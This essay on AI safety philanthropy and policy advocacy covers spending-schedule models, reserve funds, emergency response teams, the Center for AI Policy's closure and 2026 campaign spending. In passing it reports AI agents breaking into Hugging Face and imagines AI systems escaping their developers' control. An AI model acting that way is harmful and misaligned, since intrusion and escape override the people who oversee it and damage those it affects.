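In the model, returns to spending stay the same from year to year, apart from the rising cost of influence. A policy window is a change in those returns, but the model has no year in which a committee suddenly wants a bill and no quiet period afterwards. Its only alarm comes just before the end. The model can help a funder think about a deadline, but not decide how much money to hold for a series of windows.

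The model also assumes that the funder can't change when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer thought that advocates could do little to delay AGI if it was close. But rules that slow AI development are one of the main things a policy window might produce, and the model doesn't count their benefits. It also leaves out research by people outside the funder's control, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness.

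Cook's model assumes one big funder. With several funders, the problem becomes a game in which each must guess what the others will do, as in Trammell's work. The assumption is defensible for the AI safety field of 2022, which was close to having one big funder. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more", so the directions of the results deserve more trust than the percentages.

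Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tested how much an inaccurate AI timeline would hurt a funder. He compared a median of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder nearly certain of the wrong timeline could improve its chance of success by roughly 20% to 40% by correcting its forecast and changing its plan. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier date made almost no difference. A funder should avoid relying entirely on one forecast, but it doesn't need a precise one.

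Cook and Corlouer also built an alternative model in which a field either builds up skills, people and trust or uses them in a burst of direct work. For medians of 2040 and 2050, the best strategy in this model was to use no more than about 3% of this capacity a year at first. The two models are compatible because the money spent early in the first partly pays for the capacity saved in the second.

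Gan (2026) reached a similar conclusion about computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among improving its AI, safety research and serving customers. Under his baseline assumptions, the company should shift computing power from customers to safety early, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Gan's numbers are assumptions too, and a regulator in his model can limit how much customers lose, which no private donor can do. But early work has an advantage in both models because safety knowledge has to exist before the AI systems that need it.

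### The inputs in 2026

The funding figures in Cook and Corlouer's model went out of date within weeks. The pair counted $32.3 billion of wealth committed to effective altruism and assumed that about $4 billion of it was for AI. Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated fortune made up $17 billion of the $32.3 billion, and his exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. By September 2026 the outlook had reversed. Smith cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, across all causes, from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings, and Coefficient alone was on track to give $2 billion that year.

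AI forecasts have shifted at least as much. In October 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2040 for AGI, with a one-in-four chance by 2030. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median for superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He based this mainly on METR's evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

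Both changes raise the model's recommended spending rate, which is higher for earlier dates and for richer funders, who can reach the steep part of the success curve. The 2040 and 2050 columns now look out of date, and even the 2030 column was based on having about eight years to build things. For a funder who shares Jurkovic's forecast, δ in the saving rule is around 0.5, which raises the threshold for m to 3.5 if windows come every five years. If AI incidents now open a window every year, the threshold is only 1.5, so even a funder who wants to spend quickly may have reason to keep some money for the next few months.

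In July 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that philanthropists should save most of their money for the period when AI rapidly improves itself. He expected investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. Donors could then hire AI systems in place of scarce experts, which would remove the hiring bottleneck that slows most organisations' growth. On this view, money would still be useful after AGI. A follow-up, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), considers what money could do after superintelligence.

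Manifund replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. In a draft Manifund had seen, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund favoured 30% to 50%. Spread evenly, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is about 9% to 15%. Even Manifund's range is well below the rates in the model's 2030 column.

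Manifund's best point is that most future donors already hold AI shares. In a hypothetical case, a $1 billion gift would be half of this year's funding. If the donor waits for it to become $10 billion, the other money waiting to enter philanthropy will also have grown tenfold, and the gift might be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. This reasoning holds if a gift's value depends on its share of all funding, because returns that every donor earns then cancel out. Forethought lists this kind of crowding out among the arguments against MacAskill's view. He could answer that cheap AI labour will create much more to fund.

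For policy work, Manifund has the stronger case. MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning step by step in the real world, which AI labour can't speed up. Gaining officials' trust seems to be that kind of work, and faster AI progress doesn't change election dates. Manifund, which runs a programme that would benefit from more giving now, points out that political groups would spend $20 billion on the 2026 election and probably more in 2028. MacAskill also agreed that the best current grants may be those that help donors give more effectively later. A grant to train congressional staff could be one of them.

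### Smaller and faster reserves

Between spending everything and waiting for decades, a funder can hold a modest sum on terms that make it quick to use.

| Design | Who holds the money beforehand | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid-response fund | A grantmaker | Staff approve an urgent request |
| Standing credit | A funder | A trusted group draws on a limit agreed earlier |
| Conditional pledge | The donor | An event named in the pledge takes place |

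A rapid-response fund makes grants in days or weeks. Longview runs one version, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which collects donations in advance so its grantmakers can act within days. It raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, less than Ploughshares gave in extra grants in the summer of 2015. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes a related approach that gives groups working on AI policy both flexible and rapid-response money.

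Donors can also set up such a fund after the event. Founders Pledge launched one in February 2025, when the United States suspended foreign aid. Devex's *Philanthropic initiative launches long-term fund to replace USAID stopgap* later reported that Founders Pledge was replacing the emergency fund with one for longer-term changes. Waiting for the event avoids the cost of holding money in reserve, but donors must then raise the money and find recipients at the same time. The aid cuts already had donors' attention, whereas a fund launched after an obscure committee vote on DNA screening would probably not raise much.

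Deciding quickly can be worth as much as earning better returns. If deciding within days lets a fund use every policy window instead of half of them, its effective λ doubles. With windows every five years and δ at 0.3, this lowers the threshold for m from 4 to 2.5.

The reserve need not be large, because a field can use only a limited amount of extra money in a short time. If a field spends $4 million a year and can at most double that during a one-year window, it can use at most another $4 million. With δ at 0.1, holding that sum costs roughly $400,000 a year. A larger reserve would make sense only if the window lasted longer or the field could grow faster.

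With standing credit, a funder does most of its vetting before a policy window opens. For example, it could investigate a biosecurity group this year and let the group draw up to $300,000 at short notice over the next three years. The group could then hire a lobbyist on the day a hearing is announced, without writing a proposal. The drawbacks are that newcomers get nothing and that a group might draw the money for a false alarm. A funder could limit the loss from a false alarm by releasing a third of the money at first and the rest after a quick call.

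A private foundation would have to word such an agreement carefully, because a credit line that pays out only when a particular bill reaches committee could look like money earmarked for lobbying. A broader trigger, such as any major biological incident, would be safer if the charity remained free to decide how to use the money.

Conditional pledges suit individuals who don't want to part with their money yet. A donor might promise to give $1 million to a group of AI policy organisations if Congress schedules a vote on a testing law. Until then, the money stays invested and isn't subject to the legal limits on charities. The wording of the condition matters a great deal. "If a serious AI incident occurs" could lead to a dispute over whether the condition has been met, just when the money is needed. "If a committee publishes a bill" is easy to check, but by then it may be too late to influence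 the text.

A pledge may also go unpaid if the donor's finances collapse, as FTX's grantees discovered. A group that plans to hire based on a pledge can ask the donor to put the money in escrow, or at least to hold it in something other than AI shares.

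## Keeping people and proposals ready

A foundation can leave money in an index fund for five years and spend it in the week a committee publishes a bill, but experts who wait that long become less useful. A former Senate aide loses touch as old colleagues change jobs, and a modeller who stops building models gets slower at it. Experts who wait also give up other work they could have done in those years, and the best experts have the most to give up.

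A funder who wants experienced people available for the next policy window therefore has to keep them in other work until it opens. Somebody has to pay for that work, and the people have to be able to drop it quickly.

### The case for an on-call team

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, put aside his work on AI safety for a year to work on COVID-19. His account of the effort, *What we tried*, divides it into public communication in one country, advice to one European government, and a research project called Epidemic Forecasting.

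Kulveit concluded that people worried about catastrophic risks were good at acting over years, through writing books, doing basic research and recruiting newcomers, but not over weeks. Many of them believed that this century would have an unusually large influence on the long-term future. Kulveit argued that if so, the influence was probably concentrated in a few short periods, some of which would look like crises at the time. During the pandemic, Western governments closed borders and paid large parts of the population, measures that few people would have thought possible a year earlier.

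Kulveit and Gavin Leech (2022), in *Case for emergency response teams*, gave three reasons why the middle of a crisis might be the best time to act. It is clearer what would help, more resources go to the problem, and powerful people are making actual decisions. They could point to some success, since members of Epidemic Forecasting had advised legislators and international bodies. But the evidence is largely their own assessment, and confidentiality agreements prevent Kulveit from describing some of the advice. The team worked fast but still had to deal with slower institutions. According to *How we failed*, it removed a cost-benefit analysis from an epidemiology paper after struggling to get it past reviewers.

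The project was often short of managers who could also do research. It worked at all because its core members already knew each other, and Kulveit and Leech thought it would have done much better if those members had trained together beforehand.

Kulveit and Leech therefore proposed the Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT. It would have 30 to 50 reservists, including biologists, policy specialists, lawyers and managers. Each would promise a better than 90% chance of being able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. They would train together once a year for seven to 14 days, on a war game or a small real problem. A dormant legal entity, perhaps with branches in several countries, would hold some cash and be able to hire people immediately. A small permanent staff would watch for emergencies and keep track of the members' contacts, which Kulveit and Leech thought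 the team would need to influence policy.

They considered a full-time team that would wait for emergencies, but feared that the people they most wanted would have to give up too much to be "benched". Employing all 30 to 50 people this way would cost $4.8 million to $8 million a year, at $160,000 a job, which is roughly what the Center for AI Policy spent per employee. The yearly exercises would take 210 to 700 working days in total, or about one to three full-time jobs. At the same rate, they would cost $150,000 to $490,000 a year, plus the cost of the permanent staff.

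The proposal is less clear about when the team should act. It sets a "relatively low" threshold in one place and a high one in another. A low threshold would use up the goodwill of reservists and their employers on false alarms, while a high one could waste the first weeks of a short window.

### What became of ALERT

By October 2022 ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and was well into hiring a director. FTX collapsed the next month. Kulveit later said that the team had depended on an FTX grant that never arrived, and that other funders declined to provide the $200,000 to $500,000 it needed. He said some of them saw no use in preparing for volatile periods, although they were spending tens of millions of dollars on tests of AI models. The funders may have had other, unpublished reasons.

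In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, Nuño Sempere describes how he revived the idea in a smaller, cheaper form. In 2022 Sempere, a forecaster who had taken part in Epidemic Forecasting, and a colleague foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made about $19,000 on prediction markets but were disappointed that they could not do more to help people get out or prepare.

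In the handover, ALERT did not pass on its list of reservists to the new project. It asked them to sign up again, and most did not. Sempere recruited forecasters easily, but the emergency team grew slowly to nine people. Sentinel partly convened the team when Iran struck Israel in 2024. The forecasters had given a week's warning, but the team took no action.

By November 2025 Sentinel had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget, none of it for emergency response. Rai Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, called their earlier approach to the reserve team "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable". They wanted to replace it with an alert system that any volunteer could join, and asked donors for the following:

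| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Alert system, including its first year of operation | $130,000 |
| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year |
| Fund that Sentinel could spend within 24 hours | $100,000 |
| Three practice drills | $45,000 |

The total of $425,000 is within the range that funders had refused to give ALERT. Sentinel's forecasting probably survived because it produced something every week. Its five part-time forecasters cost about $85,000 a year, and their newsletter had nearly 4,000 subscribers. Donors could judge the forecasts for themselves, whereas the emergency team had met over one crisis and taken no action. Kulveit praised the forecasting but expected Sentinel's emergency response to do more harm than good. He said he could still build something like ALERT for about $1 million, though he invented ALERT and so is not a neutral judge.

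### Three ways to hold talent

A reserve of volunteers is one way to have people ready. A funder can also support a full-time advocacy group, or rely on experts in government and universities who can switch tasks.

| Arrangement | Carrying cost | Speed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call reserve | One or two weeks of each member's time a year, plus a small staff | Days, if members keep their promise | Members drift away, and officials may not know them |
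| Full-time advocacy group | About $1.6 million a year for ten people | Immediate | Donors stop paying before a window opens |
| Experts employed elsewhere | Little for the funder, because an employer pays | Days or weeks, if the employer agrees | A few people carry most of the load, or the employer wants them for something else |

Employed experts have the best record of the three. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a 2026 memo to people working on AI, argues that officials have no time to think in a crisis and fall back on what they already know. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had spent years as an academic studying financial panics and the Great Depression. No advocacy funder had to pay for those years. But old knowledge can also mislead. For example, the memo says Iraq was chosen as an enemy after the September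 11 attacks because of past history.

The WannaCry ransomware attack shows why government experts may still need outside help. In May 2017 it locked computers across Britain's National Health Service. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), credits the government's National Cyber Security Centre with coordinating the response, although the centre was new. Its technical credibility gave it authority. But some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough, and an independent researcher stopped the attack from spreading by registering a web domain.

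Research groups can also switch quickly, though this can strain their staff. The Institute for Disease Modeling, an American group, switched to working on COVID-19 during the pandemic. Its *Retrospective on the IDM COVID response* (2025) says that the pace of policy research led it to rely on "the same small group over and over again". Hiring more modellers would not necessarily have solved this, because the institute was short of people who could explore and present data very fast.

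An informal network may be enough for some windows. A commenter on the ALERT proposal listed five occasions when people from several organisations had worked together at short notice, including when the European Union began to regulate AI and when Britain planned a new resilience strategy. All five began with a government or United Nations process that gave people something definite to respond to. A formal reserve would add more in a sudden emergency, when nobody has invited comments and the people who know each other may all be busy.

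A funder can increase the supply of employed experts, as Horizon's fellowships do, or pay an employer to release someone for three months, but it has less control over what these experts work on. Many public employees can't lobby for a bill, and only an advocacy group can do so full-time.

### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023, which lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought that Congress might do nothing for years however skilful the advocates were. He wanted congressional staff to know CAIP's proposals well enough to turn to them after a warning shot, or once public pressure had built up. He believed the AI safety movement had already wasted one opening, in the spring of 2023, because it had neither a concrete policy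 nor a network to support one.

CAIP reached its full staff of ten in January 2025. In May, Green-Lowe announced that it had $150,000 left and would have to close within weeks without more donations. It shut down that year.

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, more than 90% of it for salaries and health insurance. Green-Lowe saw no good way to shrink the group. Two lobbyists already covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. When CAIP tried to do without organisers and policy experts, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. If he was right, a group like this can't cut its spending much in quiet years, because it has to stay close to full size.

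In under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million developing customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

CAIP's main difficulty shifted from hiring to fundraising within a year. In 2024 it took Green-Lowe about 80 hours to recruit an employee and one hour to raise that person's salary, because several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview and six other funders and individuals turned it down. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered specific criticisms. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had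 heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money.

Green-Lowe thought CAIP had not deserved to lose its reputation. He later said that one of its founders had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had read far too much into this. He also believed that funders favoured research over advocacy.

A former employee agreed that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups but also partly blamed CAIP, saying it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. People familiar with the funders told the employee that the problem was mainly CAIP, not advocacy in general.

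CAIP's strategy also had critics. The group asked for much more than Congress was considering, including a government office that could block the release of an AI system. Some funders worried that its lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue, commit Congress to a flawed law, or take up officials' time that a better group could have used. Green-Lowe answered that other groups were already working on modest bills and that somebody had to argue openly for binding rules. He had tested how far he could go, and found that people stared blankly when he talked about a ban on superintelligence research, but staff who heard about mandatory audits invited him back.

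The funders had not given up on standing advocacy groups. Green-Lowe named Americans for Responsible Innovation as one of the groups better placed to push moderate bills, and *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* notes that Open Philanthropy gave large grants to the group's charitable and lobbying arms. This supports the view that funders objected to CAIP in particular, either to its management or to how much it asked for. They did not publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

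Keeping CAIP open from June 2025 until the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would have cost about $1.9 million. That would have been a modest price for a group that could turn such an incident into a law, but a poor use of money if other groups in Washington could do the job as well. Either way, the donors who had paid for 406 meetings lost most of what those meetings had built. Before CAIP closed, the former employee put together a package of its internal documents to help a successor, but the staff's relationships could not be passed on this way.

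### Proposals as the cheapest reserve

Keeping a draft bill up to date costs little. If two people spend a week on it every six months, the cost is about $12,000 a year at CAIP's rates, less than 1% of its budget. Text prepared in advance has also shaped some past laws, although Congress rewrote much of it.

A proposal has to suit the people who will use it. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. gabsherm therefore recommends proposals that are short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to hold up under expert scrutiny. Advocates should circulate them early, so that staff already have a solution in mind when the problem becomes urgent.

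Turning a short outline into a bill can take many months. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework for AI regulation in September 2023 and had not published a bill based on it by the spring of 2025. Mitt Romney and three other senators published a two-page framework in April 2024 and took until December to turn it into legislation, which covered only the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The senators might have worked faster in an emergency, but a group that expects a window of a few weeks should have both a one-page summary for busy staff and the full legal text ready.

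Advocates also need to agree on what the problem is. A commenter on the checklist memo imagined someone releasing a powerful hacking model that anyone can download, leading to a wave of attacks. Politicians might respond by banning open models, which would do little about AI systems that escape their developers' control. gabsherm suggests circulating clear definitions of the main dangers before a crisis, because industry will have its own ready. By gabsherm's count, more than 3,500 registered lobbyists work on AI at the federal level.

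A definition or draft is most useful when someone trusted delivers it. gabsherm notes that members of Congress tend to listen to people close to them, often their own staff, before outside experts. CAIP tried to meet with most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter, which took two full-time lobbyists and support staff. Keeping proposals ready is therefore inexpensive mainly for a group that already has relationships in Congress or can use another group's.

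### Drafts for an international agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues apply the same idea to treaties. They think that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis, and that governments should have "off-the-shelf" agreements ready. Under their plan, countries would settle an agreement's scope and main obligations in advance and divide the rest into modules for different kinds of crisis. Existing institutions would enforce the agreement. Agreed "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, could trigger particular responses.

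The main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which committed countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. The United States had led work on a full draft years before the politics were favourable, so countries could agree relatively quickly once they were. The example supports drafting early, but it provides little evidence about emergencies, because no sudden disaster produced the amendment.

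Wilkinson and colleagues accept that governments disagree too much to settle the hardest questions now. They suggest drafting the text first and leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty for later. This may only postpone failure. Governments left the hardest dispute over the WHO Pandemic Agreement to an annex, and countries still can't sign the agreement.

The report's case studies also suggest that preparation has limits. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, its causes were clear and strong institutions already existed. After COVID-19, governments argued about where the virus had come from and whom to blame. Advocates can help build institutions and explain causes in advance, but they can't control which countries an AI disaster will hurt.

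### How quickly drafts go stale

The Kigali draft stayed usable for years because the chemicals it covered did not change, but AI drafts go out of date faster. CAIP published its model bill in April 2024 and revised it in April 2025, mainly because Republicans had taken control of Congress and the White House. The new version therefore relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Two months later the Commerce Department renamed and restructured the US AI Safety Institute, so any draft that gave the institute a role needed changing too.

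Technical definitions may go out of date as quickly as the politics change. A bill has to define which AI systems it covers, and a description of the most advanced models can soon fit ordinary ones. Other parts should last longer, such as a duty to report incidents, emergency powers to stop a dangerous system, or special pay for technical staff in government. Drafters can put the parts likely to go out of date in a schedule that an agency may update. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly advise fixing the core and keeping the rest modular.

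Nobody seems to have measured how long an AI proposal stays usable. The checklist memo recommends that every AI organisation write detailed plans for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and revise them at least twice a year. It also advises each group to work backwards from its plan to identify what is missing, such as a contact on the right committee. The memo was written for an event in early 2026, and its author has since heard that planning based on it was very helpful in the response to the Hugging Face breach that July. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that such planning can help within months, even when the group has guessed the wrong crisis.

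The memo also predicts that people will turn to their plans later than they should, because an advocate who declares a crisis too early damages everyone else's credibility. Its readers disagreed about whether the moment had already come. One thought it had, because OpenAI had stopped training. Another doubted that the United States had seen such a moment in their lifetime, and gave Pearl Harbor and Sputnik as examples of one.

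## When money arrives faster than advocacy groups can use it

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it could not raise the roughly $1.6 million a year it needed. In 2026 the main AI safety funders expected to give away roughly three times as much as in 2025, but they did not have enough people to decide where it should go. Most of this money pays for research, and private foundations can't spend any of theirs on election campaigns, so lobbying groups can run short of money even when the field as a whole has plenty.

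### How much money there is

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

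Six smaller funders bring the totals to about $540 million and $1.8 billion. All these figures are rough. Coefficient's total for 2025 includes only the grants it has published, Longview's for 2026 is projected from its pace in the first half of the year, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The OpenAI Foundation's grants also cover subjects such as AI's effects on young people. Still, giving has clearly grown fast. Berger had been prepared for Coefficient's AI giving not to rise dramatically in 2026. By late August he was telling Smith that Coefficient had spent more than twice as much that year, across all its causes, as the year before.

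Much larger sums may follow from the sale of shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, valued at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money from the company and its staff. The values below use the closing share price on 23 November.

| Source | Value | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A fund that Anthropic owns | $74 billion | The company has announced no timetable for giving |
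| Employees' pledged shares, with company matching | $70 billion | Most employees can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $118 billion | The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |

The first two sources were worth $12 billion more four days earlier, when the share price was about $95. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, let alone to lobbying. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Berger told Smith that giving away 10% of the new AI fortunes each year would come to around $40 billion annually, but he had "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient would handle.

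### The shortage of grantmakers

A grantmaker has to find a group, check that it can do what it proposes, compare it with other uses of the money and later decide whether to renew the grant. At Coefficient, this work seems to have limited spending more than a lack of good projects did. Its technical AI safety team roughly tripled in a year, to three grant investigators in late 2025, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million. Coefficient judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the team left many equally good grants unfunded in 2024. But Coefficient was judging its own work, and most of those grants have not had time to show results.

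Further growth depended on hiring, which was slow. In May 2026 Coefficient expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It often filled fewer posts than planned, and that month it extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied. It was willing to hire recent graduates, but only as many as its experienced staff could manage. Estimates of the number of people worldwide who seriously evaluate AI safety grants range from 30 to 60.

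Coefficient's staff were also spending more of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes much longer than renewing a grant or answering an application. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this.

One critic doubted that the staff shortage was as bad as Coefficient thought. He could name five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and he pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions by hiring evaluators for a month or two. Coefficient's staff gave several reasons why a good group might still need money. It might want other donors, its remaining uses for money might fall below Coefficient's standard, it might have found new uses since its last grant, or it might be waiting in the queue. The last two result from the staff shortage, and a funder could ease them by giving larger grants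 with fewer conditions to groups it already trusts. That would help research groups more than advocates, because there are few established lobbying groups to trust.

Hiring more grantmakers also leaves funders dependent on a method that needs more staff whenever there is more money. Coefficient's technical team handled about $47 million per investigator in 2025. If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would need about 85 investigators at that rate, well above the highest estimate of how many exist. Some people therefore want funders to name a result and pay whoever achieves it. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines that met set standards, and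 three vaccines had qualified by 2020.

This could work well for something like a tool for testing AI models, because a funder can specify what the tool must do. It suits advocacy badly because a new lobbying group needs salaries long before it has results, and if a bill passes, nobody can say which of a dozen groups deserves the prize. A private foundation that offered money for passing a particular bill would also be paying for lobbying, which the tax code penalises. Advocacy funders could more easily adopt simpler practices from start-up investors, such as standard terms and fixed decision dates.

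### Spreading political money or concentrating it

Advocacy gets a small part of the total. Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that spending on getting safety ideas adopted is less than a tenth of spending on research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, reports about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. Its author, who runs a think tank that does advocacy, tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

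*The Flood* (Leicht, July 2026) argued that Washington was not ready for the donors who were about to arrive. Only a handful of safety groups had a lobbying arm, a reputable super PAC and staff whom legislators already knew. A new group can't get these quickly, because it has to spend time in the city, recruit senior people with good reputations and test its messages. Leicht expected new donors either to pour money into those few groups or to hold back altogether.

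Leicht thought that sending safety money through a few similar groups would do harm, because it gives opponents a single target to campaign against and lets them weaken a large effort for a fraction of its cost. Politicians who see the fight may decide to avoid AI altogether. He also thought that once a group had enough money to win over a few legislators and candidates, most additional money would go to expensive elections that it could not reliably win. He would rather fund many groups, each able to explain AI safety to a different part of American politics. A hawkish Republican and a left-wing populist might support the same testing rule for different reasons, but neither would want to hear about it from the other's allies.

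Those groups would have to start before the money comes. Leicht suggested that existing funders recruit founders and pay for early polling, and that future donors promise money in advance to candidates and groups that share their aims. The drawback is that funders lose control, because experienced political operatives don't take tactical orders from donors.

The case for concentrating funding starts with a legislator who is thinking of sponsoring a safety bill and wants to know who will help if the industry attacks. Ten small groups with different aims can't credibly promise that help. The industry has pooled its money. Campaign Legal Center (2026), in a complaint to the election regulator, says that a handful of technology investors put more than $125 million into Leading the Future, a network opposed to AI regulation. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, gained a reputation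 for being able to end the careers of politicians its donors disliked. If Leading the Future gained the same reputation, it could influence many races without spending money on them.

Supporters of concentration also think that Democrats will lead on AI regulation and that no Democrat can build a majority against labour unions and child safety groups. AI safety groups formed an alliance with those groups in 2025 to fight a federal moratorium on state AI laws. If each new AI safety group offered Congress a different bargain, the alliance could split. Leicht accepts that his approach would cause fights among advocates, but he thinks some competition would be healthy because nobody yet knows which policy is best.

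*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that officials rarely change their minds until several independent people have told them the same thing, and that funders are wrong to consider a second group with the same message wasteful. That supports having more groups, as Leicht wants, but with one message, as his opponents want.

### The New York primary

Leicht's main example of wasted money is the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, who Leicht says was the presumptive nominee from the start. The Verge Today reported that super PACs backed by technology money had spent $19.4 million supporting Bores and that Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, had spent $8.15 million opposing him.

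Official records broadly confirm these totals. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Think Big* (2026) compile the filings for the largest spender on each side. For 9 June, the table uses two original filings, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) and Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

| Total by | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
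|---|---|---|
| 4 June | $4.2 million | $3.0 million |
| 9 June | $6.5 million | $3.9 million |
| End of the race | $8.2 million | $15.0 million |

Jobs and Democracy belongs to the Public First network, the main political arm of the safety movement. The other $4.4 million for Bores came from smaller committees. Transformer lists two, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC.

The order of events doesn't fit the claim that safety money provoked the opposition. According to The Verge Today, Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores in 2025, and the safety groups responded. An earlier filing by Think Big shows it had spent $1.2 million by mid-February. The industry seems to have picked Bores because of his law. After 9 June, Jobs and Democracy spent another $11.1 million and Think Big only $1.7 million. Leicht would reply that Think Big didn't need to match that spending. That may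 be right, but it makes his theory hard to test, since a loss would support it whether or not the other side had spent more.

Bores's side also had less of an advantage than the AI totals suggest. Campaign Finance Dashboard recorded $8.7 million in outside spending supporting Lasher by mid-June. With Think Big's money included, outsiders spent about $17 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores. The race is therefore weak evidence that political money achieves nothing, and Bores might have done worse without the spending on his side.

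The filings show how fast some donors can move. The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) from Public First, a super PAC in the same network, records $2.4 million in gifts from five employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind between 8 and 11 June, shortly before the vote. Public First passed most of its money on to other committees. No foundation could have made such gifts, and few could have decided so quickly. But a campaign spending money that fast can buy mostly advertising. The $19.4 million would have covered the Center for AI Policy's budget for 12 years.

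### What opened in 2026

Several events in the second half of 2026 drew attention to AI safety. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

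President Trump's position kept changing. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Dickens thought there was a good chance that Congress would be friendlier to regulation after the midterms. The Democratic victory makes that more likely, because from January Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. They will still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto what passes. There was an opening for executive action in 2026, which produced the June order on early access to models. It is much less clear whether there was an opening for a law, and the best evidence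 comes from a bill that two House members proposed.

### A deal now or a better one later

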